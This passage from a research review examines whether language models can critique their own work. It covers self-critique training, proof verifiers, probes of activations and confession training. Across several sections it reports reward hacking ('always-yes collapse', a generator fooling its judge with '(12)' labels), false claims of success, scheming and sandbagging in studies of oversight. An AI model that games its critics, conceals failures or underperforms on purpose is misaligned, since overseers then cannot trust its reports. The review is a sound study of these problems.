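Rewarding the model's verdicts doubled the share of wrong answers it rejected, although it still approved more than half of the wrong answers. Becoming better at solving problems did not by itself make the model a good critic, which is consistent with what Chen and colleagues found.

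Writing critiques as it worked did not improve the model's answers, and its average accuracy across five mathematics tests was about 48% with or without them. The critiques did help in choosing among several solutions, matching or beating a majority vote on both tests that Xu and colleagues tried.

#### On-policy self-play

In Bao and colleagues' method, the model solves a problem, writes several critiques of the solution, and writes several corrections based on each critique. The reward for a critique is the share of its corrections that are right. If six of eight are right, for example, the reward is 0.75. The reward drops by 1 if the critique faults a correct solution or finds nothing wrong with an incorrect one.

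Bao and colleagues trained the same two models with each method. The table compares the effect of revision on competition mathematics after each kind of training, in percentage points.

| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial corrections | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Critic-CoT | +1.0 | +1.9 |
| SCoRe | +1.3 | +2.7 |
| On-policy self-play | +4.2 | +5.3 |

The exact size of their advantage is uncertain because elsewhere in the paper, the final accuracies for on-policy self-play are two to three points higher than those used for this table, while those for the other methods are the same. A separate test supports rewarding critiques. Without that reward, the Qwen model's average accuracy across four mathematics tests fell from 78.4% to 73.2%.

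These results show that prompted self-critique fails partly because models haven't been trained to do it. They do not show that self-critique is better than using a separate critic, because none of the three studies trained a separate critic of the same size on the same data. The models also didn't learn to criticise entirely by themselves, since each began by imitating critiques from a stronger model (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5 or Qwen2.5-72B).

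### DeepSeekMath-V2

A program cannot check a proof written in ordinary language the way it can check a number against an answer key, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) needed a critic to reward good proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained one, which they call a verifier, and then used it to teach a generator to assess its own proofs.

#### Training the verifier

Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier read a proof, listed its problems and gave a score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians' score.

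Under this reward, a verifier that gave a bad proof the right score would earn full reward even if it had invented every problem it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing flaws now lowered it.

The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. But the same meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and the reward, so some of the rise could reflect analyses that better matched what the meta-verifier rates highly without being better.

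#### Training the generator

Shao and colleagues found that when a generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The generator could improve its proofs when it received outside criticism, but it did not judge them as strictly as the verifier did. Shao and colleagues give no figure for how often this happened.

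In Shao and colleagues' setup, each generator starts from the verifier's weights, so it has already learned to find flaws before it trains to write proofs. A lack of mathematical knowledge may therefore not be the main reason it misses flaws in its own proofs. Training to write proofs may have weakened its ability to find them. Judging the proof in the same response that produced it may also have contributed, since Khullar and colleagues found that models were worst at judging code under that condition. Shao and colleagues did not test the generator in a fresh session.

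Their remedy was to reward accurate self-assessment. The proof's score from the verifier makes up 76% of the generator's reward. The other 24% depends on how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's and on the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis. With a well-argued analysis, the possible rewards include:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
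| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the generator has a proof that will score 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is *p* if it gives the proof a 1, and 0.76*p* + 0.24(1 − *p*) if it gives it a 0. The two are equal when *p* is 0.5, so giving the proof a 1 produces the higher reward only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. Deliberately writing a bad proof and giving it a 0 produces a reward of 0.24, which is never better on average than making a real attempt and giving it the more likely score.

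#### Keeping the verifier current

As the generator improved, its errors became harder for the verifier to find, so Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times, because one attempt may catch a flaw that another misses. The meta-verifier then checked the reported flaws. If it confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a valid flaw, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

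#### What the trained generator could do

The final generator revised its proofs until it gave itself full marks or reached the attempt limit. On 31 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, average scores improved substantially as the limit rose from one attempt to eight. The proofs it rated highest also scored higher than its average proof. The verifier awarded all these scores, so they measure agreement with the teacher more directly than mathematical correctness.

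Human experts graded a more demanding test, in which the final generator also acted as its own critic. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

This is the best evidence here that training can overcome a generator's tendency to approve its own failed work, at least in mathematics. It also makes the distinction between self-critique and a separate critic less sharp, because DeepSeek needed a dedicated critic during training but not afterwards. The paper does not compare the result with a generator trained on proof scores alone, so it is unknown how much the self-assessment reward contributed.

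### How each design can fail

#### One model in both roles

Training fails most clearly when a model's own verdicts determine the reward for its answers. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions by turning each request into a checklist. If a user asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an answer that meets two of these requirements should earn two-thirds of a point. But a model that fills in its own checklist can earn a full point for the same answer by marking every requirement as met.

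The model learned to approve its own answers too often. Its score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps, while the reward it gave itself rose. Dash and colleagues call this *always-yes collapse*. They reduced it by also training the model on checklists with known answers and penalising it for approving too much.

Shared weights alone do not cause this collapse. Xu and colleagues also used one model for both roles, as did Bao and colleagues, but both groups checked its answers against an answer key, so the model could not raise its reward by approving a wrong answer. After training, Xu and colleagues' model judged 21% of its answers wrong, when 29% actually were, and they found no evidence that it was exploiting the reward. Sharing weights is therefore most dangerous on tasks without an answer key, where developers also most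 need a critic.

Other risks of joint training remain mostly theoretical. Learning to answer might interfere with learning to criticise, so Xu and colleagues switched between the two goals every 40 steps as a precaution. A model might also concentrate on the easier task. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) notes that judging solutions usually earns higher rewards than writing them. Its developers therefore weighted the judging reward according to the quality of the solutions, to prevent what they call "degenerate shortcut behaviors".

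#### A separate critic

Training a generator does not change a separate critic's weights, so it cannot make the critic more lenient. Dash and colleagues trained with learned checklist verdicts and raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points. But a generator can learn to write answers that a separate critic wrongly approves, and it has plenty of time to do so if the critic never changes.

None of these studies measures how often this happens. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the experts' grades are some evidence against a severe problem, because the proofs that passed all 64 of the model's own checks included complete solutions to very hard problems. The automatic scoring carries a related risk. If the verifier always misses a certain kind of error, proofs that contain it will receive a 1 and train the next verifier to accept it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic scores agreed well with experts'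 judgements, but do not give the rate of agreement.

The risk of rewarding invented flaws is better documented. Shao and colleagues' original reward checked the verifier's score but not its critique, so a verifier could be rewarded for a correct score even if it made up the flaws. The meta-verifier's ratings rose after they closed this loophole, which suggests that some of the earlier analyses contained unsupported criticism. A shared model would have the same incentive if its reward depended only on the verdict. In either case, the remedy is to check the critique as well as the score.

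### What would settle the choice

To test whether a critic benefits more from separate weights or from training on the generator's latest errors, researchers could train three designs from copies of one model, using the same problems, answer keys and computation. In the first, one model would learn both to generate answers and to critique them. In the second, a separate critic would keep training on the generator's latest answers. In the third, a separate critic would stop training early. If the second design's critic beat the third's, and the first design did as well as the second, training on recent errors would matter more than separate weights.

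Because copies share the original model's false beliefs, the experiment would also need a critic of similar strength from another developer, trained in the same way on the same generator's answers. Every critic should judge answers from every generator, as in the factorial experiment Song proposes. The researchers should compare critics at the same false-alarm rate. If the outside critic were better only at catching persistent errors, which a generator makes every time, developers would have a reason to pay for one even after training a good self-critic.

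Finally, the researchers should repeat the training on tasks such as writing proofs, with the critics' verdicts as the only reward and human experts grading a hidden sample throughout. If a design's reward kept rising while the experts' grades fell, its generator would be exploiting its critic. If a shared model avoided this for as long as a separate critic did, and caught as many persistent errors, the main reasons for using a separate critic would no longer hold.

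## Does a model report the flaws it can detect?

Detecting a flaw is useful only if the critic reports it. For example, the generator in DeepSeekMath-V2 judged its own flawed proofs to be correct. It may have missed the flaws, or it may have detected some sign of them and not reported it.

A model may not report a flaw because it doesn't detect the flaw, because it detects that something is wrong but can't describe it, or because it could describe the flaw but doesn't. Undetected flaws require a more capable critic, and flaws that a model detects but can't describe require practice at writing critiques. If a model withholds flaws it could describe, the developer has to change what the model gains by staying silent.

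### Telling the reasons apart

Suppose a model answers 505579 + 900050 with 1505629 and doesn't warn that it might be wrong. A researcher could show the model equal numbers of right and wrong totals like this one, ask whether each is right, and then ask it to identify the wrong digit.

| What the model does when asked | Likely reason for its silence |
|---|---|
| Judges right and wrong totals no better than chance | It did not detect the error |
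| Rejects the wrong total but blames a digit that is right | It could not state the error |
| Names the wrong digit and its correct value | It could have reported the error but did not |

The first row is ambiguous, because a model that withholds flaws might also do so when asked directly. To rule this out, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. They can look for signs of the error in the model's activations, or reward honest reports and see whether the model reports more flaws. Neither method is conclusive. For example, training a model to report flaws may also make it better at finding them.

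### Detection and critique on one scale

Saunders and colleagues measured how much of what a model detects it can also explain. To put both abilities on one scale, they had the model write two answers to the same question, then used either detection or critique to choose the better one. They compared three scores:

- *Generation* is the average quality of the model's answers, which is what choosing at random would give.
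- *Discrimination* is the quality of the chosen answers when the model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw and the researchers take the one with the lower estimate.
- *Critique* is the quality of the chosen answers when the model writes a critique of each answer, a checker decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers take the answer that comes off better.

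A person checked the critiques of summaries, and a program with the correct answers checked the critiques for addition and the other tasks with definite answers. Every role used the same weights, so the critic should have had access to the same information as the discriminator.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting any sum right and answers each of 100 sums twice. On average, both answers will be right for 25 sums, both will be wrong for 25, and only one will be right for the other 50, so the choice between answers matters only for those 50. Choosing at random picks the right answer for 25 of them, which gives a generation score of 25 + 25 = 50 out of 100, or 50%.

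If the model's estimates point to the right answer for 40 of the 50, the discrimination score is 25 + 40 = 65%. For the critique score, suppose the model correctly names a wrong digit in 20 of the 50 wrong answers, and the checker rejects every other critique, including all those of right answers. The 20 accepted critiques lead to the right choice. The other 30 choices are made at random, and 15 of them will be right, so the score is 25 + 20 + 15 = 60%. The discriminator-critique gap is 5 percentage points.

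| Task | What a critique has to name | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | Any real fault | Discrimination |
| 3-SAT (a form of the SAT puzzle about logical formulas) | A part of the formula that the values fail to satisfy | Discrimination |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critique |
| RACE (multiple-choice questions about a passage) | A wrong answer and the correct option | Critique |

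On summaries, the gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. On most of the other tasks it may have shrunk as models improved, but on RACE it grew. Saunders and colleagues conclude that larger models still had relevant knowledge that they did not express as critiques. The models date from 2022 and were trained only to imitate examples, so the gaps may differ in size for current models.

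#### The checker's contribution

A model may be better at naming an error than at telling whether there is one, probably because the checker has the correct answer and the discriminator doesn't. A critic can suggest a flaw it has little confidence in, and the checker discards the suggestion if it is wrong, but nothing filters out the discriminator's mistakes in this way.

A critic can raise its score under these rules even by guessing at random. The sample RACE item has two questions with four options each. If one of the two answers is wrong, a random guess will pick the wrongly answered question half the time and then the correct option a third of the time, so one guess in six is valid. At that rate, guessing would settle about eight of the 50 choices in the example above and raise the critique score from 50% to 54%, while a discriminator that guessed would stay at 50%.

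Saunders and colleagues suspect that critique would score below discrimination on addition and RACE if the model had to judge its own critiques, but they did not test this. They expect the effect to be small for larger models, and they point out that having a person check the critiques is a real advantage in practice. The critique score is therefore a reasonable measure of how useful a critic is to someone who can check its claims, but it overstates what the critic could establish alone.

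On summaries, discrimination scored higher than critique even with the checker's help, which makes the result more convincing. Showing the checker eight critiques of each answer instead of one raised the critique score, but it still seemed lower than the discrimination score. In another test, the largest model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones, with no person checking. The more critiques it wrote, the better its ratings of them separated the two kinds of summary, but the improvement appeared to level off before matching its direct estimates of whether each summary was flawed.

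A discriminator can also do well without detecting any particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a labeller's writing style and has learned that this labeller's summaries tend to have faults. Such a model would have no specific error to describe in a critique. Writing style can't explain the gap on 3-SAT, so that result is better evidence that a model can detect that an answer is wrong without locating the error.

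### Reading errors from activations

Researchers can also look for signs of an error that don't appear in the model's output, by training a probe to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal of correctness is strongest at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier studies had mostly used activations from the end of the response, where the signal is weaker.

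The table compares their probes with asking the model whether its answer is true, for two small models on three tests. The figures are AUROC scores, for which 0.5 is chance. They asked the model in two ways, and the table shows the better result.

| Model and test | Asking the model | Probe before the answer begins | Probe at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trivia | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
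| Mistral-7B, Winobias | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, trivia | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

In another experiment, each model answered each question 30 times, and the probe chose among the answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error. The gains were large on questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one.

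*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of *hidden knowledge* more strictly. It measures a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which a given score ranks the right answer higher. An *external* score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an *internal* score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

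They tested three open models on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The external scores included the probability that the model would call an answer true when asked. The internal score beat all of them, by a relative 40% on average. With that gap, a model that ranked 50% of pairs correctly by the best external score would rank 70% correctly by the internal one. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

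On 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A self-critic with access to that score could reject the model's wrong answers, but asking the model to try again would almost never help.

Reasoning models carry similar information while they work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split such models' reasoning at words like "wait" and "alternatively" and trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was right. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.7, and one for a 32-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.9 on AIME, a mathematics competition. A probe of Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, did much worse than a probe of a reasoning model built from the same base.

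Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to stop the reasoning once an answer looked right. This cut token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy, and they conclude that the models encode correctness but "fail to exploit it". The result shows that the models kept reasoning after reaching a right answer, but not that they failed to report wrong answers they had detected.

### What a probe can't show

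A probe may find information about an error in a model's activations even when that information has no effect on what the model does. In that case, it would be wrong to say that the model detected the error and failed to report it.

Some of a probe's success may also have little to do with the answer. In the table above, probes predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.82 before the model began its answer. There was no error to detect yet, so these probes were presumably recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' probe was about 65% accurate when it read activations a tenth of the way towards an intermediate answer, compared with 79% at its best.

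Probes also learn from labelled examples of the same test, while the model judges its own answers without such examples. Winobias, for example, tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. A probe trained on it might predict errors by recognising sentences that go against the stereotype, even if the activations did not represent whether the answer was true.

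Probes trained to detect errors on one task tend to work less well on different kinds of task, which suggests that models don't have a single general signal of error. Orgad and colleagues found that, except between tasks that call for similar skills, their probes rarely did better than a simple measure of how probable the answer's words were. Zhang and colleagues found that probes transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems, but a probe trained on either set did worse on logic puzzles than one trained on the puzzles.

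Comparing several answers to the same question removes the influence of difficulty. Two results hold under this comparison: the gain from choosing among 30 answers, and the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured. They also trained their probe on different facts from those they tested it on, so it could not have memorised the answers. But their definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, and they could try only a few. A better way of asking might have drawn out more of the knowledge.

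An experiment that changes the activations would be more informative. Tsui steered models along the direction that separates their own errors from a user's, and the models corrected more of their own errors. Researchers could also steer a model along the direction a probe finds for "wrong". If the model then began to reject right answers, its verdicts would depend on the information the probe reads. If its verdicts did not change, the probe would have found something the model doesn't use when it judges an answer.

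### How training affects admissions of failure

A model that can recognise a failed attempt must still learn to say so, and reinforcement learning usually rewards only success. Feng, Goodman and colleagues studied how such training affects whether models admit failure in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026). Their main task was Countdown, in which a model combines four numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 27 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with (7 + 5) × 2 + 3. They began with models that already admitted many of their failures, then trained them with rewards only for correct solutions. They define *failure disclosure* as the share of failed attempts that the model acknowledges.

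This training discourages admissions of failure. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program lowers the probability of the words in attempts that score below the group's average. An admission appears in a failed attempt, so its words become less likely too. The effect counted against admitting failure in all 517 groups that the researchers checked for it. When they exempted the admission from this penalty in three pairs of training runs, disclosure rose by 19 percentage points on average.

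Training did not consistently make the models less candid. Before training, the main model admitted 67.7% of its failures on the test problems. Across 20 separate training runs, the average afterwards was 62.8%, but the results varied widely, with ten runs ending above the starting point and ten below.

| Model | What differed between runs | Failures admitted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
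| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Random seed (20 runs) | 26–90% | 34–49% |
| OLMo-2-1B | Random seed (20 runs) | 7–90% | 38–49% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rounding in the calculations (6 runs) | 19–85% | 33–46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, told to report failures | Random seed (8 runs) | 6–63% | 30–62% |

Two versions of a model can therefore solve about the same number of problems while one reports most of its failures and the other reports few. A model that doesn't report a failure may just stop or may falsely report success. Across its 20 runs, the main model falsely reported success after between 9% and 28% of its failures.

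Feng and colleagues found the same result with a phrase unrelated to failure. They trained models on examples that sometimes included "Thanks for the question", with no rule about when to use it, and after further training its frequency ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly. Admissions of failure seem to vary mainly because the reward for solving problems does so little to determine whether a model makes them.

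Feng and colleagues also looked at the point at which models fail to admit an error. Models nearly always reached a place in their response where a report could begin, but they differed greatly in whether they then admitted failure. Inserting the paragraph break that normally came before a report made admissions more frequent. Adding a message that the attempt was wrong did not make admissions more consistent. Some models could evidently admit a failure they would otherwise have left out, without any new information about the answer. But the break might also have triggered a learned habit of admitting failure, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show whether a model that reported no error had recognised one.

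Penalizing drift from the original model on failed attempts made disclosure more consistent. In the main model, the standard deviation between runs fell from 19 to 9 percentage points, though the model solved somewhat fewer problems. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the share of failures followed by a false claim of success fell from 27% to 14%, and the share that ended without comment fell from 21% to 2%. That model also solved slightly more problems.

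These are small models on artificial tasks, and smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large variation. Still, the results bear on how developers report honesty in *system cards*, the documents that accompany a new model. A disclosure rate measured on the released model is weak evidence about the next one, even if the developer repeats the same training and gets the same capability scores.

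### Training a model to confess

If rewarding only success leaves admissions to chance, a developer can reward the admissions themselves. The difficulty is that a model may then lose reward for its answer by drawing attention to a fault in it. OpenAI avoids this by giving each output its own reward. After the model has answered, a further instruction asks for a confession, which has to cover:

- every instruction and goal that the answer should have met, stated or implied
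- whether the answer met each one, with evidence
- any doubts or difficult judgements along the way

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so admitting a flaw doesn't reduce the model's reward.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect this to produce honesty even when the judge can be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a program that passes the tests without doing the job. It will get more reward by cheating. When it then has to confess, denying that it cheated might fool the second judge 50% of the time. But the model can also admit what it did and point to the lines of code where it cheated, which a judge can easily confirm. If the judge accepts that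 admission 90% of the time, the model will get more reward by confessing honestly than by lying.

A model keeps any reward it got by cheating even if it confesses, so training it to confess doesn't discourage cheating. OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it.

#### What the tests found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions, invented facts and *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. On average across these tests, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. The share of misbehaviour it left unconfessed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of its responses, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

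A second experiment used a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of the actual length, and the judge increasingly accepted this. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This supports the argument that admitting a trick is easier than defending it. However, many faults are harder to confirm than a wrong word count, which anyone can check once the model points it out.

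OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to genuine confusion, where either the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore seems to help with flaws that a model would otherwise withhold, and much less with those it hasn't detected. Most of the errors that self-critics fail to report in mathematics and factual questions are probably undetected rather than withheld. OpenAI's explanation is uncertain, however, because a model that successfully concealed a flaw would look just like one that had missed it.

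Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. When it had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to call the behaviour a failure instead of saying that it was unsure. The exception was a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit, which is what a supervisor would most want to know.

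The confession's fixed format limits what it can reveal. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly about everything on the list and still not mention a problem that nobody asked about. They also gave confessions to another model to detect certain influences on the answers, such as a hint in the prompt. In many cases, that monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning, though the confession sometimes helped.

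### The generator's knowledge and the critic's independence

Suppose a coding agent tells its user that it tested a program on large files when it used only small ones. A separate critic that sees only the program can't tell that this is false. If it also has the record of the session, it can check which tests the agent ran without relying on the agent to report them. The agent's advantage over the critic is then limited to what the record leaves out, such as a shortcut the agent took because it expected nobody to check.

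Barak and colleagues suggest that the generator may have an advantage over a separate critic because, while it confesses, it can still use the activations from when it wrote the answer. These may hold information that never appeared in its written reasoning, and a critic with different weights would compute different activations from the same text. Whether this improves confessions is unknown. As of January 2026, they had not compared a model's confessions about its own work with its confessions about another model's.

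Confessing in the same conversation may also expose a model to self-attribution bias. Khullar and colleagues list confessions among the methods that present the work under review as the model's own, which is the condition that produces this bias. Training for honesty may overcome it, but none of these experiments tested whether it does.

A separate critic has no incentive to hide flaws in the answer, and confession training removes that incentive for the generator while it writes its report. But differences between training runs show that retraining the generator can change how honestly it reports its own flaws, while a separate critic stays the same.

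A confession is most useful for finding shortcuts that the generator took knowingly, while a separate critic is most useful for finding errors that the generator did not notice. A confession can also make the critic's work easier, since confirming one admitted fault takes less effort than searching a whole answer. The separate review is still needed when the generator confesses to nothing, because a generator that missed its own error would be expected to report no flaws.

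### Flaws that a model can't put into words

Honest reporting doesn't help if the model can't explain the problem. As Saunders and colleagues point out, most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photograph of a cat doesn't show a dog. A model might similarly learn that programs with a certain structure tend to fail, without being able to point to a faulty line.

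Requiring a critique in such a case may make matters worse. The model's suspicion is correct, but a supervisor can reward only claims they can check, so the model has an incentive to offer some other fault that is easy to confirm. The real problem would remain in the answer. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address flaws a model can't articulate. Citing Christiano, Cotra and Xu's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, they say this may be a core difficulty in making AI systems do what people intend.

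They also describe a case where critique works better than a simple verdict. Suppose no human expert has discovered a common kind of security flaw. People would label programs containing it as safe, so a model trained on their labels would learn to approve such programs. A critic that described the flaw could still succeed, because an expert might recognise the danger once it was explained, provided the expert could follow the explanation.

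Probes might get round the problem, because they read a model's activations and don't need it to explain anything. But a probe learns from labels. If people can't tell which answers are flawed, a probe trained on their judgements may learn to predict what people believe rather than whether an answer is flawed.

Developers could instead train a probe on problems that people can check and then use it on harder ones. Zhang and colleagues tried a modest version of this with a reasoning model of eight billion parameters. A probe trained on AIME problems had an AUROC of 0.80 on that competition. Probes trained only on easier mathematics scored 0.69 and 0.76, so they still ranked many of the answers correctly. But the probabilities they gave differed from how often the answers were right by an average of 25 to 28 percentage points, compared with 10 for the probe trained on AIME. The researchers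 could measure this error because the answers to AIME problems are known, but they could not have measured it on problems that nobody can check.
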